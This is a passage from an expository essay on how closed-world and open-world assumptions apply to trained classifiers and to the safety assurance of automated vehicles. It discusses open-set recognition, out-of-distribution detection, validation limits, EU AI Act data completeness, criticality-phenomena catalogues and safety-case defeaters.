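Machine-learning researchers also adopted the phrase "closed world", but it is less clear where they got it. In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, contrasted "open set" recognition with systems that make closed-world assumptions, and credited nobody for the term. They may well have taken it from database theory, where it was more than 30 years old, but they used it to mean something different, that every object in a test belongs to a class in the training data. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues use it the same way in *Beyond the closed-world assumption*.

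For a program trained to recognise dogs, frogs and birds, the assumption is:

∀x (Dog(x) ∨ Frog(x) ∨ Bird(x))

Here x stands for any image the program may receive. Reiter's rule would deny particular facts, such as that image 7 shows a dog, whereas this sentence only rules out a fourth class. It is closer to the house buyer's closing statement that anything that fits the door is one of five keys.

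Many classifiers have the closed-world assumption built into their arithmetic. They compute a score z for each class and convert the scores into shares with the softmax function, which divides eᶻ for each class by the sum of eᶻ over all the classes. Suppose a photograph of a raccoon scores 3 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for bird. The shares are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. They must add up to 1, so nothing remains for "none of these". For this reason, Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading such a share as the probability that the answer is right. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) blame the same forced choice among known classes when networks confidently assign a familiar class to images that people find meaningless.

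Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a recognition problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the program has to identify. With ten classes of each kind, openness is 0. It rises to about 0.29 if the test contains 30 classes, and to about 0.86 if it contains 1,000. An experimenter can calculate openness because they chose the test. Nobody knows how many classes of object there are on a road, so the formula needs a total from another source, as does the recall of a knowledge base.

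They also defined a risk for open space, the region far from any training example. A common kind of classifier separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", however little it resembles any dog in the data. The open space risk is the fraction of the "dog" region that lies in open space. If the region has a volume of 100 and 10 of that is near known dogs, the risk is 0.9.

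In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) proved that if a classifier's scores fall with distance from the known examples, a strict enough threshold eliminates the risk of labelling inputs far from those examples as a known class. They add that the classifier may then generalise very little or not at all. For example, a program that accepts only near copies of its training images will rarely mistake a raccoon for a dog, but it will also reject most dogs.

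Their paper then describes "open world" recognition, in which the program labels strange inputs as unknown, people name them, and the program learns the new classes, so the list of classes is never final. This works for new things that look new, but *Learning and the Unknown* points out that a system may not register an unknown input as uncertain. Black ice, for example, can look like an ordinary wet road.

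The term "closed-world assumption" later acquired another meaning, which concerns probability distributions. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) defines the closed-set assumption as the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. In October 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* used "closed-world assumption" to mean the belief that all future inputs will come from the training distribution.

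In this sense the assumption is no longer about a list. It can fail even if nothing new appears, for instance if rain becomes five times as common as in the recordings. Even when it holds, the data can have a gap. If a sign appears in one image in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 images has about a 37 per cent chance of not including it (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

### Purpose, context and realisation

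Validation means checking that a system does what people need, whereas verification checks it against a written specification. According to Poddey and colleagues, validation involves a purpose (such as automated driving), a context (such as German motorways by day) and a realisation (such as a particular car). They argue that nobody can write down any of the three completely.

A system's purpose depends partly on unspoken expectations. People can often judge what a car should have done in a particular situation, but they cannot list all the situations beforehand, so they write general requirements that others may interpret differently. The context in which the system operates has endless characteristics and keeps changing. The implemented system is also hard to describe because its behaviour comes from the interaction of many components.

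Which conditions matter also depends on the car's sensors. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may not matter unless the car has a sensor for it. Poddey and colleagues treat this dependence as a further difficulty, but it can also shorten the list. A maker that leaves out radar can take radar reflections off the list, though it has to put them back if a later model adds radar.

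Endless characteristics don't by themselves rule out a finite description, but Poddey and colleagues have a better argument based on testing. Every description of the world rests on assumptions, and engineers usually derive both the design and the tests from the same description. A team that has never thought of carnival costumes will leave them out of both the training data and the tests. The car then passes, and the result seems to support a description that is wrong. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument. The problem can arise even if the list of characteristics is finite, because a single omission is enough to cause it.

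They recommend "assumption monitors", which check during operation that the assumptions behind the design still hold, and fallbacks such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Validation would continue as long as the cars are in use. They admit that some errors will escape both the tests and the monitors until a serious loss reveals them. They aim for a car without unreasonable risk because they think a perfectly valid one is unachievable.

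### The same gap with and without machine learning

None of this is unique to trained systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* gives the invented example of a car driving past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. The car's specification doesn't mention hidden areas, and nobody has yet decided how to build the car. A car built to that specification would go too fast even if it followed hand-written rules.

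If the makers use machine learning, they can repair the specification by requiring that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The problem of a condition missing from a list then becomes the problem of a label missing from a dataset. This direct connection suggests that the open-world argument is mainly about the road and only secondarily about training data.

Training makes the omission harder to see. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues observe in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) that developers used to state their assumptions explicitly, whereas many assumptions in a trained system are implicit in its architecture and training data. A reader may notice that a specification never mentions hidden pedestrians, but it is much harder to notice that a million images include no such case.

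Ullrich and colleagues suggest checking the implicit assumptions with out-of-distribution detection, which compares the inputs a car receives with its training data. Such a detector can report a difference that nobody listed beforehand. But it may also report differences that don't matter, such as a bus in a new colour that the car would still have recognised, and it might miss the black ice.

Abrecht and colleagues also see an advantage in the lack of an explicit specification. Networks suit tasks such as recognising pedestrians because nobody has to specify in detail what a pedestrian looks like. For image recognition, training achieves something like what McCarthy wanted for boats, which was for a program to conclude that a boat can be used without a list of everything that could prevent it.

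### What carries over to data

A dataset is a sample of cases, and a trained model produces answers for cases outside that sample. The consequences of an omission therefore depend on the system.

| System | What happens to something its makers left out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database under the closed-world assumption | The answer is "no" | An unlisted flight does not exist |
| Ontology under the open-world assumption | The answer is "unknown" | Someone may be on the road |
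| Closed-set classifier | It gets a known label | A raccoon is a dog |
| Open-set classifier | It gets the label "unknown" if it is far enough from the known examples | A raccoon is unknown, and so perhaps is an odd-looking dog |

The open-world argument starts from the premise that safe behaviour depends on certain conditions of use. This applies to a car controlled by a trained model as well as to a rowboat.

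The premise that the data must cover every relevant condition is too strong, because a gap need not cause an error, as with the unfamiliar stop sign. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that classifiers that do better on known classes also tend to do better at detecting unknown ones, so work on the listed conditions can help with the unlisted ones. However, *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models trained on images and text from the internet and found that even with this much data, they were still vulnerable to unknown classes.

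Coverage isn't sufficient either, because a model can fail to learn what its data cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a model that fails to learn a traffic sign in its training data because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score.

Whether anyone needs a complete list of conditions depends on what they want to show. A developer who claims that the data include every relevant condition needs such a list, and the images cannot establish that it is complete, just as the school's entries and the buyer's five keys could not.

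A developer who claims only that the car will rarely fail doesn't need a list. Counting failures on a random sample of roads is enough, as it was for the household robot in kitchens. To be 95 per cent confident that a car crashes less than once in 100 million kilometres, its makers would need about 300 million kilometres without a crash. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular task, changes the model's behaviour and makes earlier proofs of its safety obsolete. An update could therefore force the makers to start counting again.

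This method relies on another assumption, that future roads will resemble the sample (the "closed world" of the 2025 review). The recordings can't establish this, because they are compatible with many different futures. But the assumption is easier to work with than a claim of completeness, because it can be roughly true and makers can keep checking it. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in cars with no broken parts, takes this approach. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, it requires makers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor cars in use for new risks.

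Poddey and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether a sample is representative without analysing which features of the context matter. They also consider mileage alone hopeless for losses that are extremely rare but systematic. Both objections are fair. A fleet tested only in dry months could drive 300 million kilometres and provide very little evidence about snow. Someone has to think of seasons to notice this, but they don't have to think of everything else that could go wrong in winter.

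The remaining premise, that nobody can have a complete list, is unproven for roads, as it was for boats. The weaker claim, that nobody knows how to verify that a list is complete, is true for an ordinary public road. So the open-world argument still shows that nobody can currently demonstrate that the training data for such a road cover every relevant condition, but it leaves open whether someone can demonstrate that the car is safe enough.

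### Completeness for a declared purpose

One reply is that completeness was only meant to be relative to the operational design domain, the conditions for which the maker designed the car. As with the delivery robot's 20 conditions, anyone can check that the data include every combination of weather, road and time of day the maker has declared. This check is useful because it finds gaps that haphazard collection would leave, and buyers can see what the maker has checked.

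But passing this check does not show whether the data include pedestrians hidden behind parked cars. Abrecht and colleagues describe the declared domain as a coarse, approximate description. The maker can add detail, such as the colour of clothing or the texture of the road, but the number of combinations becomes practically infinite long before the description reaches individual pixels.

The car also has to stay inside the domain, and its maker can't fully control whether it does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car that finds a bridge closed and takes a tunnel under the river instead. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, its declared domain is the whole world, so the declaration excludes nothing.

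The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also makes completeness relative to a system's purpose. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". The European Commission's 2021 draft had required data to be "free of errors and complete", without those qualifications. A strict reader of the draft could have demanded a proof of completeness that nobody knew how to give. The final text seems to require a serious effort instead, and it requires providers to identify relevant gaps in their data and ways to address them.

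Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles. Under the Act, most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

### Counting the conflicts nobody can explain

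Westhofen and colleagues reply more boldly that the list for road traffic may be finite and that engineers could recognise when it was nearly complete. Their list consists of "criticality phenomena", factors associated with a higher risk of accidents, such as heavy rain or a pedestrian hidden from view. Earlier work had produced a catalogue of about 300, and they wrote 16 of these in logical form.

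They assume that there are finitely many such phenomena and that each leaves recognisable traces in data. They justify this by comparison with human driving skills. Presumably they reason that people learn to drive acceptably from limited experience, so there can't be endlessly many separate things to learn. That is plausible, but people may cope with new situations without relying on a list.

The procedure starts from traffic conflicts, such as near misses, which engineers find by measuring, for example, how hard a car has to brake. For each conflict, they check whether a phenomenon on the list explains it. If none does, they add the new phenomenon to the list. As the list approaches completeness, unexplained conflicts should become rarer.

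This is a good method because the evidence comes from the road and can contradict the list. It also avoids part of the problem of misleading tests, since engineers can notice a near miss even if they did not foresee its cause. But a falling rate of unexplained conflicts is not evidence that the list is finite. Suppose infinitely many phenomena cause conflicts, and the most common causes half of them, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on. Once the ten most common are on the list, only one conflict in 1,024 remains unexplained, but infinitely many phenomena are still missing.

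The rate is useful even if the list never ends. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If engineers have studied 2,000 conflicts, each with one main cause, and ten causes have appeared only once, the chance that the next conflict has a new cause is about 0.5 per cent. Like the driver's leak term, this method estimates the total chance of the missing causes without identifying them, and it assumes that traffic stays the same.

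The method also depends on what counts as an explanation. Westhofen and colleagues tested their program on 16 short scenes of traffic, about three minutes in all, filmed by drones at four junctions in Aachen. It found 114,922 instances of criticality phenomena, or 628 per second of traffic. Many were trivial, such as a car blocking someone's view of a lane marking. With so many phenomena present, an engineer could attribute almost any near miss to one already on the list, so unexplained near misses would become rare even if the list were incomplete. Westhofen and colleagues also question whether their definitions are specific enough.

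Some traces may also go unrecorded. In one of the scenes, a driver braked sharply for a pedestrian who had been hidden behind parked cars, but the program did not register strong braking because the deceleration was just below its threshold of 4.61 metres per second squared. A recording that doesn't show whether cars are signalling can't reveal any phenomenon that involves indicators, however many hours it runs.

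The ontology can also express completeness directly. One of the questions it should answer is whether every scenario belongs to at least one of the listed classes:

Scenario ⊑ S₁ ⊔ S₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Sₙ

The symbol ⊑ means "is included in", and ⊔ means "or". The formula is the house buyer's closing statement with classes of traffic scenario in place of keys. Westhofen and colleagues ask, for example, whether right turns and left turns cover everything. They do not if a car can go straight on. As with the keys, no number of recorded scenarios will entail the formula without a further premise that somebody has to justify. Westhofen and colleagues did not include the question of coverage in their trial.

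### Unknown conditions as grounds for doubt

Carmakers usually present the evidence for a car's safety in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe. In Assurance 2.0, an approach to such arguments developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the argument should include the reasons for doubting it. Bloomfield and Rushby call these reasons defeaters, a term from philosophy. For example, if an object looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it undermines the belief that it is red, because the lamp could be making it look that way.

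"The training data may lack a relevant condition" can be a defeater for the claim that the car recognises pedestrians. Once it is in the argument, the makers have to respond by producing evidence against it, changing the car, or accepting the doubt as a remaining risk and explaining why that risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to examine the doubts so thoroughly that they are confident, though not certain, that no credible new information would change the verdict.

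Under circumscription, a shorter list of obstacles makes it easier to conclude that nothing prevents an action. But an assessor who finds only three defeaters in a safety case for a car should suspect that the search for defeaters was not thorough.

The list of defeaters may itself be incomplete. The makers could add the general defeater "there is something nobody has thought of". This is as hard to check as McCarthy's "nothing prevents it", but it is worth including because some safety measures work whatever the cause. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path doesn't need to distinguish a person in a carnival costume from an electric scooter or a fallen ladder. But this measure doesn't protect against black ice, and on a motorway an unnecessary stop can itself cause a crash.
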